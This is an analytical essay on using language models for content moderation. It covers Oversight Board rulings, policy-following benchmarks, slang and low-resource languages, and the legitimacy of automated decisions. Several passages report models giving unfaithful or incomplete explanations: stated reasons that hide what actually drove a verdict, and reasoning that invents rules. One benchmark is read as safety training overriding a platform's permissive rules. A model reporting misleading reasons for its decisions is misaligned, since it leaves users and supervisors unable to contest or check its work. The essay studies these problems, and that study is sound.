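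The same writer later analysed more than 100 of the Board's cases. The Cato Institute reports that the Board allowed 90% of the left-coded speech it considered and 41% of the right-coded speech. The difference could be due to bias, but the right-coded posts may also have contained more slurs and attacks on protected groups, or the Board may have selected different kinds of cases from each side. To test these explanations, researchers would need pairs of posts that differ only in their politics, or at least several people to code the cases without knowing the outcomes.

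Engineers who tune a model to match the Board's rulings will probably reproduce this gap without finding out what caused it. If the Board was biased, its critics would consider a model worse if it scored higher on agreement with those rulings.

### Predicting, reporting or passing on

One option is to have the model predict the majority's decision. A platform needs a verdict on each post, and if it has agreed to treat the Board as the final authority, the majority's view is the obvious target. But the majority depends partly on who hears the case. Suppose that 12 of the Board's 20 members would remove a post and eight would keep it. If the Board chose its panels of five at random, about 30% of them would have a majority for keeping it. Review by the full Board should correct some of these results, but even a model that understood every member perfectly might not always predict the ruling.

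A model could instead report the split, for instance by estimating that 60% of experts would remove the post. This is more honest about a hard case, and a platform could use the number to choose a milder measure than removal, such as a warning label. But the estimate is hard to check. The decision on the immigration posts, for example, mentions a majority and a minority but doesn't give the vote. Running a model 16 times doesn't solve this, because getting 12 answers in favor of removal shows how much the model's answers vary, not how many experts would agree. To check the estimate, researchers would need posts that many experts had judged separately. The reclaimed-slur data that Chance and Chang used comes close, since it keeps every annotator's label.

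The remaining option is to pass the case on. Alipour and colleagues favour sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to a more experienced one. This makes most sense when the recipients can do something the model cannot, such as find out who wrote the post or decide what a vague rule should mean. Their decision about a rule can then be added to the policy, so that the model can handle similar posts itself. Where values conflict, the argument for leaving the decision to people rests on their authority to make it, since they have no special access to a correct answer.

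Passing hard cases to a panel creates a lot of work. If one in seven of the hate speech appeals that Meta received in February 2024 had gone to a panel, the panels would have had a million cases that month. Passing cases on also depends on recognising which ones are hard, and the reviewers who looked at the Knin cartoon never escalated it. A model may be as confident when it misinterprets a post as when it interprets one correctly, so a platform that uses a model to choose which cases to pass on also needs experts to check a random sample of the cases the model decided itself.

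## Novel cases

A novel case can be easy. If the ads site banned ads for parrots tomorrow and a user posted "Parrot, two years old, £200", no model would have seen the rule in training, but any model that read it should get the answer right. By contrast, a model has probably read a great deal about Zwarte Piet, but the case is still hard, and experts disagree about whether a platform should remove depictions of the character.

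A case can be new in four ways, and each requires something different from the model.

| What is new | Example on the ads site | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The site bans ads for flat-faced dogs | To apply the text even where its training suggests another answer |
| Content or slang | Users write "60 biscuits" to mean £60 | To work out the meaning from context, or a current glossary |
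| Facts | The government bans bird sales during an outbreak of disease, and the site forbids illegal sales | Up-to-date information |
| Language or culture | A user writes the kitten ad in Faroese | Knowledge of the language and of how people use it |

A platform can add a policy, a glossary or a fact to the prompt if someone notices that the model needs it, but it is much harder to give the model knowledge of a language that way.

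### Rules kept out of training

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, tested models on 543 conversations between customers and company chatbots. Each conversation came with a business-style policy, typically about ten rules long, and the model had to decide whether the chatbot had broken any of the rules. None of these rules appeared in the training data for the researchers' own model, also called DynaGuard. That model had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta had trained on a fixed list of harms.

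A small Qwen model started with an F1 of 26.7% on this test. Training on ordinary safety data raised it only to 33.3%, while training on conversations with thousands of different policies raised it to 75.4%. Learning to apply policies therefore helped the model with unseen rules much more than learning to recognise harm did, although the similar format of the training and test conversations may also have contributed.

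Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested models on less familiar policies. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 chatbot conversations. The first had separate rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third had a similar structure but used invented concepts that the policy defined. A model had to name every broken rule and no others. GPT-5.5 did this in 54.0% of cases with the first kind of policy, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third.

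The third level has about 33 rules per policy, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, these scores would mean that GPT-5.5 judged about 96% of individual rules correctly at the first two levels and 94% at the third. The invented concepts made the task harder, but much of the fall in the score came from the longer policies.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which is meant for custom policies, scored 38.6% at the first level and 2.0% at the second. Its second-level score rose to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, together with the related exceptions and conditions. With the invented concepts, it scored only 8.0% even when asked this way.

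### Rules that reverse the usual answer

A model can make the correct decision under a new policy without using the policy. If the policy bans insults and the model flags an insult, it may have followed the policy, or it may flag insults under any policy. Testing the same post under a second policy that allows insults separates these explanations, because a model that follows the policy should now leave the post up.

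In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from 265 images and 28 policies. For example, a medical site's policy might allow nudity in an educational picture that a family site's policy would block. The table shows how often each model was right about an image under a single policy, and how often it was right under both of two policies that require opposite decisions on the same image. Tossing a coin would get both right 25% of the time.

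| Model | Single decisions right | Both sides right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| People | 89.0% | Not reported |

The first three models have newer successors that may do better. The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on pairs of policies that require opposite answers for the same image. Its accuracy on single decisions fell from 86.3% on policies it had seen in training to 69.9% on new ones, where Gemini scored 78.3%. It was still better than Gemini at judging the same image correctly under both policies in a pair.

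*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes similar training on text and images, with rules edited so that the correct label sometimes changes. The training raised accuracy from 65% to 74% on the company's own test with changing rules. Both methods resemble the way Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory policies.

Deleting a rule is another way to reverse the correct answer. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a policy and removed only the broken rule, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B gave that answer 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard gave it only 36% of the time, despite its good results on unseen rules. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when Li and colleagues reordered the rules, which should make no difference. They were promoting a competing model, but their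 results show that a model can score well on unseen rules without relying on them.

A model's safety training may explain some of its apparent failures to follow a policy. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the same 2,000 texts under rules for four different sites. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the rules for shopping reviews, which ban insults, and 0.51 under those for esports chat, which allow most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training overrode the more permissive rules.

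The model may have ignored the esports rules' permission for some insults, but far fewer texts break those rules, so precision would fall even if the model's error rates stayed the same. To show that the model ignored the permission, the researchers would need to report how often it flagged the allowed insults.

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) measured how often two small, older models changed decisions they had made without a policy after receiving a stricter or looser one. Under a stricter policy on medical claims, Llama 3.1 8B reversed only 10% of its decisions to leave a claim up. The paper interprets this as resistance to the policy. But the 10% is a share of all the claims the model had first allowed, including well-supported ones that the stricter policy also allows, so many of those decisions should not have changed.

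Their fine-tuning results have the same problem. After training on a strict policy against slurs and offensive language, Llama reversed 75% of its decisions to allow hateful posts and 79% of those to allow offensive posts, but only 5% for posts that were neither. Barreto and colleagues count the last figure as a failure, although it is close to what the policy requires. Recording the model's decisions without a policy is a good starting point, but the test also needs the correct decision for each post under the new policy.

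Written reasoning does not reliably help models follow changed rules. It helped Qwen3-4B in the deletion test, and greater reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 most with the invented concepts. In the test with four sites, written reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. PolicyShiftGuard did better when its developers trained it to answer without reasoning. A platform would have to test whether reasoning helps with its own model and policy.

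### New slang and coded speech

New slang is a different problem, because the model may interpret the policy correctly but fail to detect that it applies. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment that the nonprofit CyberWell submitted to the Oversight Board in October 2026, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The video includes the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

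A model that had not encountered this use of the juice box emoji might still infer its meaning from the references to Hitler, Auschwitz and the number. It would have much less context if someone posted only the emoji under a photo of a rabbi. A moderator who knew the code could add it to a glossary in the prompt, but would also have to explain there that most people use the emoji to mean juice. CyberWell campaigns against antisemitism and chose its examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often models miss such posts.

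Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured errors on coded speech more systematically in *Lost in Moderation*, sending five million queries from four datasets to five commercial moderation services. All five services missed too much coded hate speech, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

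The two kinds of error share a cause. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". A service that treats those words as a warning sign will flag a post that defends the group and miss an attack that never names it. Making the service stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

These results are from early 2025 and apply to ready-made services, not to current language models given a platform's policy. They also concern coded speech in general, much of which may have been in the training data. Testing new slang would require expressions that appeared after a model's training ended. Researchers could run the model on these expressions with and without a glossary. If the glossary fixed the errors, the model had lacked information about the slang. If it did not, a better glossary would probably not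 help much.

### Languages with little training data

In March 2026, Meta said that its new AI systems worked in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously. It also said they could adapt to regional code words, slang and emoji meanings. Even if the 98% figure is exact, the remaining 2% is more than 100 million people.

The claim is about language coverage, and Meta gave no accuracy figure for any language. A system that understands enough Amharic to catch an obvious scam may still misjudge an Amharic joke about a politician.

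The tests of custom policies do little to check the claim. Dong and colleagues used only English text, Song and colleagues wrote their policies mainly in English, and CoPE's developers tested it only in US English. A high score on any of these tests is therefore poor evidence of how well a model moderates content in Faroese or Amharic.

*Think Outside the Data* (2025) gives reasons to expect worse results in less-used languages. Technology companies often consider moderation in these languages unprofitable, even when they have millions of speakers. Researchers get little reward for the difficult work of building labelled datasets. Institutions in richer countries sometimes build models without local experts, and those models often fail when a decision depends on local context. For some Indigenous languages, developers have relied on Bible translations, which contain few examples of the insults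 people use online.

Translating posts into English first would not solve the problem. In the Polish case about *murzyn*, the Oversight Board had to decide whether the word was a slur or a neutral term for a Black person. A translator would have to choose one of those meanings, and so would decide the question before the model applied the policy.

In an independent test, native speakers of each language could collect local posts, including slang and jokes, and label them under the same policy. Researchers should report precision and recall for each language. Translated posts would be easier to produce, but they would miss expressions that exist only in the local language.

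### The fake video of a Scottish councillor

A model may interpret the policy, the language and the words of a post correctly and still lack a fact about the world. The Oversight Board's September 2026 ruling on a fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland shows which facts might be needed. In the video, posted to Facebook in November 2025, she appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", since white people do it too. The user put it in an album with a photo of her and other named women at a protest against the far right.

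The councillor and another user reported the video. Both later appealed, but no human reviewer at Meta looked at it until the other user took the case to the Board. Meta then decided that the video broke no rules and needed no AI label. The Board considered three policies, and different facts mattered for each.

| Policy | Main question | Majority's answer | Other views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Conduct | Does the video accuse refugees as a whole? | Yes, remove it | It is political speech about the councillor's supposed views |
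| Misinformation | How harmful is the deception? | Add a "High Risk AI" label | A milder label, or removal |
| Bullying and Harassment | Is she a public figure? | Yes, so the policy does not require removal | None in the Board's summary |

A model would need to know that the video was fake to decide on a label. The soundtrack does not quite match the councillor's lips, but a model given only a transcript could not notice that. It might not recognise a local councillor either, and a web search that found no such speech would not prove that she never made one. Meta did know that the councillor had reported the video herself, which was a useful clue. A platform could include this in the prompt, though a politician might also report a real video that embarrassed her.

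The majority's reason for removing the video was that it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A model could reach that conclusion from the words alone, so it could get the verdict right without the new facts and still miss the deception and the question of whether to label the video.

The closest earlier ruling is probably the Board's 2025 decision on the German post about "gang rape specialists". In both cases, Meta thought the post might accuse only some members of a group, while a majority of the Board thought it accused the whole group. A model that followed the German ruling would remove the video. It could also decide that the ruling didn't apply, because the German post attacked immigrants directly, while the video falsely attributed words to a politician to discredit her. The case was hard as well as new, since a minority of the Board took much the same view of the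 video.

### Testing a model on later decisions

The councillor's case would be a fair test only for a model that had not already learned the result. Suzor and Nelson's 13 matches out of 15 cannot rule that out. A better test would separate the cases by time:

1. Use only rulings issued after the model's training ended. Ideally, the Board should also have announced the cases after that date, because public discussion can reveal Meta's position and the main arguments.
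2. Give the model the post and the facts in the case file, without the Board's interpretation of them.
3. Supply the version of the policy that the Board applied, and only precedents from before the ruling.
4. Turn off web search, or block anything published after the case began.
5. Score the outcome and the reasons separately.

No published study of moderation appears to meet all five conditions. Research on predicting court cases shows why they are necessary. In one example in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a model's prediction of a US appeal looked perfect because the model was recalling the ruling, which was issued two weeks after the date it was supposed to be predicting from. Retrieval caused the same problem by finding the later ruling.

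Telling a model to ignore later events is not enough. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a model that was told to ignore events after 4 June 2018 in a disability benefits case. It still cited supposed court decisions from later that June and from August. Those decisions went against the claimant, who in fact won, so they were misleading as well as forbidden.

The third condition matters because platforms often change their policies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that nine language models tended to apply a newer law when an older one governed the case, even though they did well on questions about the law. Simple hints about which law applied helped substantially. A moderation model might apply the looser hate speech rules that Meta adopted in January 2025 to a dispute about an earlier post. The prompt should therefore include the policy version that governs the post and state its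 date.

The main drawback is the small number of cases, since there might be only a few months of later rulings to test a new model on. To get more cases, researchers could use other appellate bodies' decisions and have several experts judge recent posts before any ruling is public.

With so few cases, scoring the model's reasons as well as its outcomes adds useful information. Graders could list the main issues in each ruling before they see the model's answers, then check which ones it identified and how it resolved them. In the councillor's case, a model might remove the video simply because it is fake, which is the right outcome for a reason the majority rejected. Another might leave it up because it attacks the politician and not refugees, which is the wrong outcome but matches the minority's reasoning. Scoring only the outcome would give the first model full marks and the second none.

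## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If a model removes the Scottish councillor's video only because it is fake, its written reasons may reveal the mistake. The mistake is harder to catch if the word "rape" alone produced the decision but the model gives the majority's reason, that the video accuses refugees as a group.

How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. In moderation, they do three jobs:

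1. They let the user contest the decision. Someone who knows that the ads site removed her kitten ad over the £60 can send in the vet's bill.
2. They let a supervisor check the decision. If the reason misreads the policy, the supervisor can reverse the verdict and look for other posts with the same mistake.
3. They let later deciders follow or distinguish the decision. The £40 ruling covers a dog ad with receipts only because the site gave the receipts as its reason.

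### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform that restricts a user's post to give that user a statement of reasons. The platform must disclose whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative, and whether it used automated means to find the post or decide on it. If it considers the post illegal or in breach of its own terms, it must identify the legal ground or term it relied on and explain why it applies. It should also tell the user how to challenge the decision. Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a software vendor's guide, lists an internal complaint, out-of-court dispute settlement and the courts as options.

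For the kitten ad, the statement might read: "Our software found and removed your ad. We allow rehoming only without payment, and you ask for £60 per kitten." Details of how to appeal would follow.

The law requires platforms to state the ground "relied on", which suggests the real ground and not just a defensible one. But a platform that copies a model's stated reason into the notice doesn't know whether that was the real reason. The public database of these notices, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, can't show this either, because it contains only what platforms reported.

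### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the verdict. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and correct under the policy if the rule and facts it cites support the verdict. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

Suppose the model removes the kitten ad and cites the £60 price. When an engineer deletes the price, the model still removes the ad. When the engineer restores the price and deletes "nine weeks old", the model leaves the ad up. The age led to the removal, perhaps because breeders tend to mention it. The stated reason is plausible, and correct if the policy bans all fees, but it is not faithful to how the model decided. Citing the kittens' age would be a very poor justification under the policy, but much more useful to a supervisor.

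An explanation written after the verdict cannot have affected it. Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, but the post is still in the model's input and can also influence the verdict directly.

*ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes checking whether a moderation model's reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from that reasoning. Both checks are useful, but the unfaithful explanation of the kitten ad would pass them. ConsisGuard's training data came from a teacher model that received the correct verdict and then wrote a rationale for it. Training on these rationales teaches a model what a good justification looks like, but they don't record how anyone reached the verdict.

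### Whether a valid reason is enough

Keydar and colleagues write that the "reasoning" a model offers for a moderation decision gives "(only) the impression of explainability". They argue that the model's internal process is too complex for a platform to explain clearly to users, which threatens due process. Suzor and Nelson are more hopeful, accepting that a model's outputs are probabilistic but exploring whether its decisions can come with reasons that are "logical and verifiably correct".

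Both sides can accept that a model's explanation may not describe how it actually reached its decision. They disagree about whether the explanation must do that or only needs to give valid reasons for the decision.

Human judges' reasons are not always faithful either. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges, but none of them mentioned it in their explanations. In three cases, roughly 10%, a judge's decision contradicted the reasons given. GPT-4o's decisions never contradicted its reasons, and it cited the statute in 76% of its explanations, compared with 34% for the judges. Its explanations were therefore more consistent and more lawyerly, but not necessarily more faithful.

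A valid stated reason is enough for precedent, even if it isn't what led to the ruling. Later deciders have to follow or distinguish the reason the ads site recorded in the £40 case. The stated reason can also be enough for an appeal, if the site must restore the ad once the user rebuts that reason. But if the same model hears the appeal and finds another reason to remove the ad, the user's rebuttal won't get it restored.

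A model can give a valid reason for every removal and still enforce a rule selectively, so Keydar and colleagues are right to worry on this point. Suppose 100 ads ask for a fee in breach of the policy, and half are written in a regional dialect. The model removes 40 of the 50 dialect ads but only 10 of the others, citing the fee each time. A supervisor who read all 50 explanations would find every reason valid but would not see the bias. To detect it, the supervisor would have to compare the removed ads with those that stayed up.

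### Experiments on faithfulness

In the refund experiment on past cases, Yao and colleagues recorded some of the models' reasons. DeepSeek denied the hot water request in all six runs when the prompt showed three weaker complaints marked as denied, and approved it in all six when the researchers changed only those labels to "approve". In the reason printed for one of these approvals, DeepSeek cited the matching policy criterion by number and said that the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not work. It did not mention the labels, although changing them had reversed the verdict. The printed reasons are abridged and come from single runs, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

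Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured it on a task close to moderation. They wrote 100 prompts that each combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Five models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, rated each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three kinds of risk that had influenced the rating most. The researchers then ran two tests on each passage, three times each:

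- To test whether it was necessary, they deleted it and counted how often the rating changed.
- To test whether it was sufficient, they deleted the other risky passages and counted how often the rating stayed the same.

In 25.8% of responses, a risk the model had not named scored higher on necessity than the lowest-scoring risk it had named, and in 8.9% the same was true for sufficiency. These omissions are substantial because a model that named three risks from the prompt could leave out at most one. The models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

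The same models did worse when they matched clients with financial advisers using 18 facts about each client. An unnamed fact scored higher than the weakest named one in about 58% of responses on both tests. A moderation prompt that includes the user's history and a long discussion might be more like this task. More reasoning effort reduced some omissions. On the risk ratings, GPT-5.4 left out a more sufficient factor in 25% of responses without reasoning and 3% at the highest setting.

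*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. After a rejection, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 65.0% of cases, GPT-5 in 59.5%, and a system called LLMMatch in 48.9%. In some of the remaining cases, the patient may have had another disqualifying condition that the model detected but did not state, which would make the explanation incomplete rather than false.

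Explanations also appear to contain some information about how a model behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they had its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A supervisor can therefore learn something from reading many explanations, but shouldn't rely on any one of them.

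None of these experiments tested decisions about real posts under a platform's policy, so the rate of unfaithful explanations in moderation is unknown.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and a platform can read it along with the final explanation. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss-safeguard, it told developers they could review this reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. In its more cautious technical report, OpenAI explains that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, and sometimes includes rules that are not in the policy, because OpenAI did not directly optimize the reasoning during training.

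Not rewarding a model's reasoning has an advantage, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to produce it regardless of what drives its verdicts. But reasoning can be incomplete even without that pressure. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) reviews earlier studies, including one of reasoning models, which found that models' reasoning omitted hints they had used. Li and colleagues argue that free-form reasoning in moderation models tends to treat the policy superficially and rely instead on what the model learned about safety in training.

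OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes the model's raw reasoning as meant for developers and safety practitioners, not for general users. A platform that follows this advice has to write a separate explanation for the user. That explanation might differ from the reasoning, and the reasoning might differ from what produced the verdict.

### True reasons that don't help the user

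A true reason can still be too incomplete for a user to fix a post. Suppose the ads site bans all fees and also bans ads for animals under ten weeks old. It removes the kitten ad and mentions only the fee. The user drops the fee and reposts the ad, and the site removes it again because the kittens are nine weeks old.

Arunkumar V gives an exact condition for avoiding this. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a removal, and let C be the facts the explanation cites that the user can change. Changing those facts can save the post only if C includes at least one fact from every set:

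C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

Here R₁ is {fee} and R₂ is {age}. An explanation that cites only the fee misses R₂.

Arunkumar V had 20 models explain denials made by exact rule systems, including US rules for public housing and student aid. In cases with several possible reasons for denial, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason still didn't cite enough facts for the person to get approved by changing them. The strongest commercial models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of these cases, while the smallest open models did so in 23% to 70%. Asking for every rule behind the denial raised this rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%.

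In this experiment, the models were explaining another system's decisions. The same would be true on a platform where a classifier removed a post and a language model wrote the notice. Gemma-4-31B, one of the best open models, fell from 97% to 58% without the text of the rules.

The study also tested models as judges of these explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely differed between helpful and unhelpful ones. When asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 97% of the time. A platform that uses a model to check its notices should therefore ask the model whether the user could act on them.

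### Testing an explanation

A platform can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one fact it cites and running the model again. If the explanation cites the £60 price, an engineer can delete the price and see whether the verdict changes. The engineer should also change facts the explanation doesn't mention, such as the kittens' age or the user's dialect, to see whether they affected the verdict too.

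If an ad breaks two rules, removing the fee won't change the verdict, even if the fee was one of the real reasons. Verdicts also vary by chance. If a model changes its verdict in 20% of reruns of an unedited post, at least one of three reruns of an edited version will differ about half the time, even if the edit is irrelevant. The engineer therefore needs to rerun the original post as well. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may itself affect the decision, so the test should use the same prompt as the live system.

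Checking citations is easier. Software can confirm that a cited clause exists in the version of the policy that applied, that any quotation matches it word for word, and that a cited precedent is on record with the stated outcome. A person then has to check that the clause means what the model claims, and that the earlier decision rested on the reason the model gives for it. These checks catch invented rules, but a model may cite a rule correctly without having relied on it. A rule can also affect verdicts without being cited. Majumdar and colleagues could test for this by rerunning the posts with a prompt that omits the Bluesky rules neither model cited, and seeing whether the verdicts change.

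Experts can also grade the model's reasons with the verdict removed. They would read the post, the policy and the reasons, then judge whether the reasons apply the policy correctly and which verdict they support. Hiding the verdict keeps graders from approving weak reasons because they agree with the verdict. If the graders infer a different verdict from the model's, its reasons contradict its verdict.

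Majumdar and colleagues did something similar, though their graders could see the verdicts and were not expert moderators. Where Gemma and Qwen disagreed, two researchers separately judged which model made the better decision and which better supported its own decision with policy. They agreed little on either question (kappa was 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for support). When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on which had better support in 60% of cases, but on which decision was better in only 40%. A platform doing this would need several graders per post, and probably a more precise question than which reasons are better.

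A platform can also design the system so that the verdict has to follow from the stated reasons. The clinical-trial study does this by deriving both the reasons and the verdict from formal conditions. The ads site's three yes/no questions would also do this, since reporting the answers faithfully explains how they led to the verdict. The site would still need to test how the model arrived at each answer.

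## Who may decide, and how decisions are appealed

A moderation decision is correct if the policy and the facts support it. It is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to decide and followed a fair procedure. Legitimacy gives even the losing side a reason to accept the decision.

If the ads site bans all fees, it is right to remove the kitten ad. But if it does so without telling the user or giving her a way to object, she can fairly complain about how it made the decision, even though the decision was correct. If a court hears both sides and then misreads the evidence, its ruling is wrong, but the loser should normally still comply unless a higher court reverses it.

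Meta decides what people may say on Facebook without the authority that courts and legislatures get from constitutions and elections, so it has to justify its power in some other way.

### Huang's case against judging models by accuracy

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, which he revised in 2025, objects that research on language models as moderators measures little besides accuracy. His argument has four steps:

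1. Some cases have no answer that all reasonable people would accept.
2. Greater accuracy has costs, and choosing which costs to bear is a decision about values.
3. Easy cases have clear answers, so a platform should give those answers accurately, quickly and openly. In hard cases people can't agree on the result, so the platform should justify its decision and let users take part.
4. Moderation is part of how a platform governs its users, and a platform without a democratic mandate has to earn its legitimacy.

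Huang concludes that we should judge models by what they add to a platform's legitimacy, of which accuracy is only one part.

As evidence of lasting disagreement, Huang counts 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years. At least one justice dissented in 26 of them, and the court split five to four in seven. The court takes mostly contested cases, so these figures exaggerate how often experts would disagree about ordinary posts. But Huang's argument depends only on some disagreements persisting, and they clearly do.

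Platforms have to trade off wrongful removals against missed abuse, and test results can't settle which they should tolerate more of. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Huang points out that 99.99% accuracy would still be worrying if the remaining errors mostly affected LGBTQ users or racial minorities. At that accuracy, a billion decisions would include 100,000 errors.

Huang calls a case hard if the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose or with moral principles. For example, Facebook's rule against child nudity conflicted with the value of a historic news picture, the "Napalm Girl" photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed the photograph, then restored it. Facebook also removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the comment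 broke the rules as written, but overturned the removal because it conflicted with Facebook's values and human rights norms.

This definition is too broad to support Huang's conclusion. One of his examples is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead", which an American might read as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and a Dutch reader as an old slur. A moderator who finds out who is speaking, and to whom, can probably tell which meaning was intended, and a decision that gets those facts wrong is a mistake. Accuracy stops being a useful measure only when people who know all the facts still disagree, which happens in far fewer cases than the definition covers.

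### The jobs Huang gives to models

Huang would not have language models decide most posts. He thinks classifiers handle easy cases well enough at lower cost, and that trained experts are better at hard ones. He gives models four supporting jobs:

1. Picking out hard cases. A platform can use the model's confidence, ask it the same question several times to see whether the answers vary, or check whether it disagrees with a reviewer.
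2. Explaining decisions to users, including decisions made by classifiers or reviewers.
3. Giving reviewers background, such as the cultural context of a phrase.
4. Talking with users who want to contest a decision, reword a post or comment on a rule.

In his proposed workflow, classifiers sort posts by type and decide those covered by clear rules, such as copyright violations. A language model screens the types that often need judgment, such as hate speech. Reviewers take the cases the model marks as hard and those that users appeal, and they can ask it for information and a draft explanation. Experts hear the most important cases and any that users still dispute.

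Huang would keep models out of easy decisions mainly because they are slow and expensive. A model may need a few seconds per post, longer than a classifier takes. But by his figures an ordinary reviewer takes 10 to 30 seconds, so a platform that replaces reviewers with models, as Meta is doing, can work faster.

Writing explanations is the riskiest of the four jobs, because a plausible explanation may not give the real reason for the decision. Huang admits this and suggests that regulators might give users a right to contest explanations, but a user who believes a false explanation has no reason to contest it.

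### Wrongful removals at scale

The main objection to Huang is that wrongly removing a post is an injustice even if the platform explains the decision well. A good explanation does not help someone whose post about a protest followed the rules but was restored only a week after the protest ended.

Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts a month and 5% of those removals, or 500,000, are wrong. Lowering the error rate to 4% would prevent 100,000 wrongful removals. If one in ten affected users appealed at the original error rate, even a perfect appeals process would restore only 50,000 posts.

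The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) supports this objection. The Board accepts that platforms need automation to find violations at scale, but warns that platforms relying only on tools that assess context poorly can remove too much content and interfere disproportionately with free expression. A mistaken removal can also affect more than one post, because platforms may restrict accounts with a record of violations. Technical improvements can therefore protect a good deal of speech, as Meta's changes to how it detects breast cancer posts did.

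Huang can reply that his framework requires accuracy in easy cases, with errors spread fairly between groups. But he assumes existing tools already do reasonably well on those cases. The breast cancer posts would have been easy for almost anyone to judge after reading them, yet Meta's software removed them. Accuracy is also part of legitimacy, since a platform that removes posts its own rules allow exceeds the authority it claims under those rules.

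### Douek's doubts about the Oversight Board

Outside review can make a platform's decisions more legitimate only if the reviewing body deserves trust. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) examines how the Board won acceptance. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to create it in 2018, many critics expected a powerless body that would make Meta look respectable. Within a few years, newspapers covered its decisions much as they cover court rulings, and civil liberties groups, US lawmakers and London's Metropolitan Police had sent it comments.

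Douek credits the Board with independence, useful reforms and new information about Meta's systems, but thinks it has neglected its most important work. It has not explained what human rights norms written for governments should mean for a company. It tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations, but not whether users are better off as a result. In the most controversial cases, it has often avoided giving a final answer. In 2021, for example, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but left the company to decide how long it should last.

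Douek concludes that public acceptance is a poor measure of success, because an institution can gain it by looking like a court and avoiding controversy. Huang's approach also has this problem. If legitimacy means only that users accept decisions, a platform could increase it by adding a polite chatbot that changed nothing. The test has to be whether users have good reason to accept the decisions.

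Some of the Board's later work answers part of this criticism. In its 2025 decision on the Polish and German immigration posts, it gave a clear ruling on a divisive subject and published the minority's reasons.

### The Board's position on automation

In its 2024 paper, the Board asked platforms to tell users whether a person or a machine had removed their post and to let them add context when they appealed, but it did not ask for a person to make every decision. It also asked platforms to test their systems on the most vulnerable users and in languages other than English, and to give outside researchers access to data.

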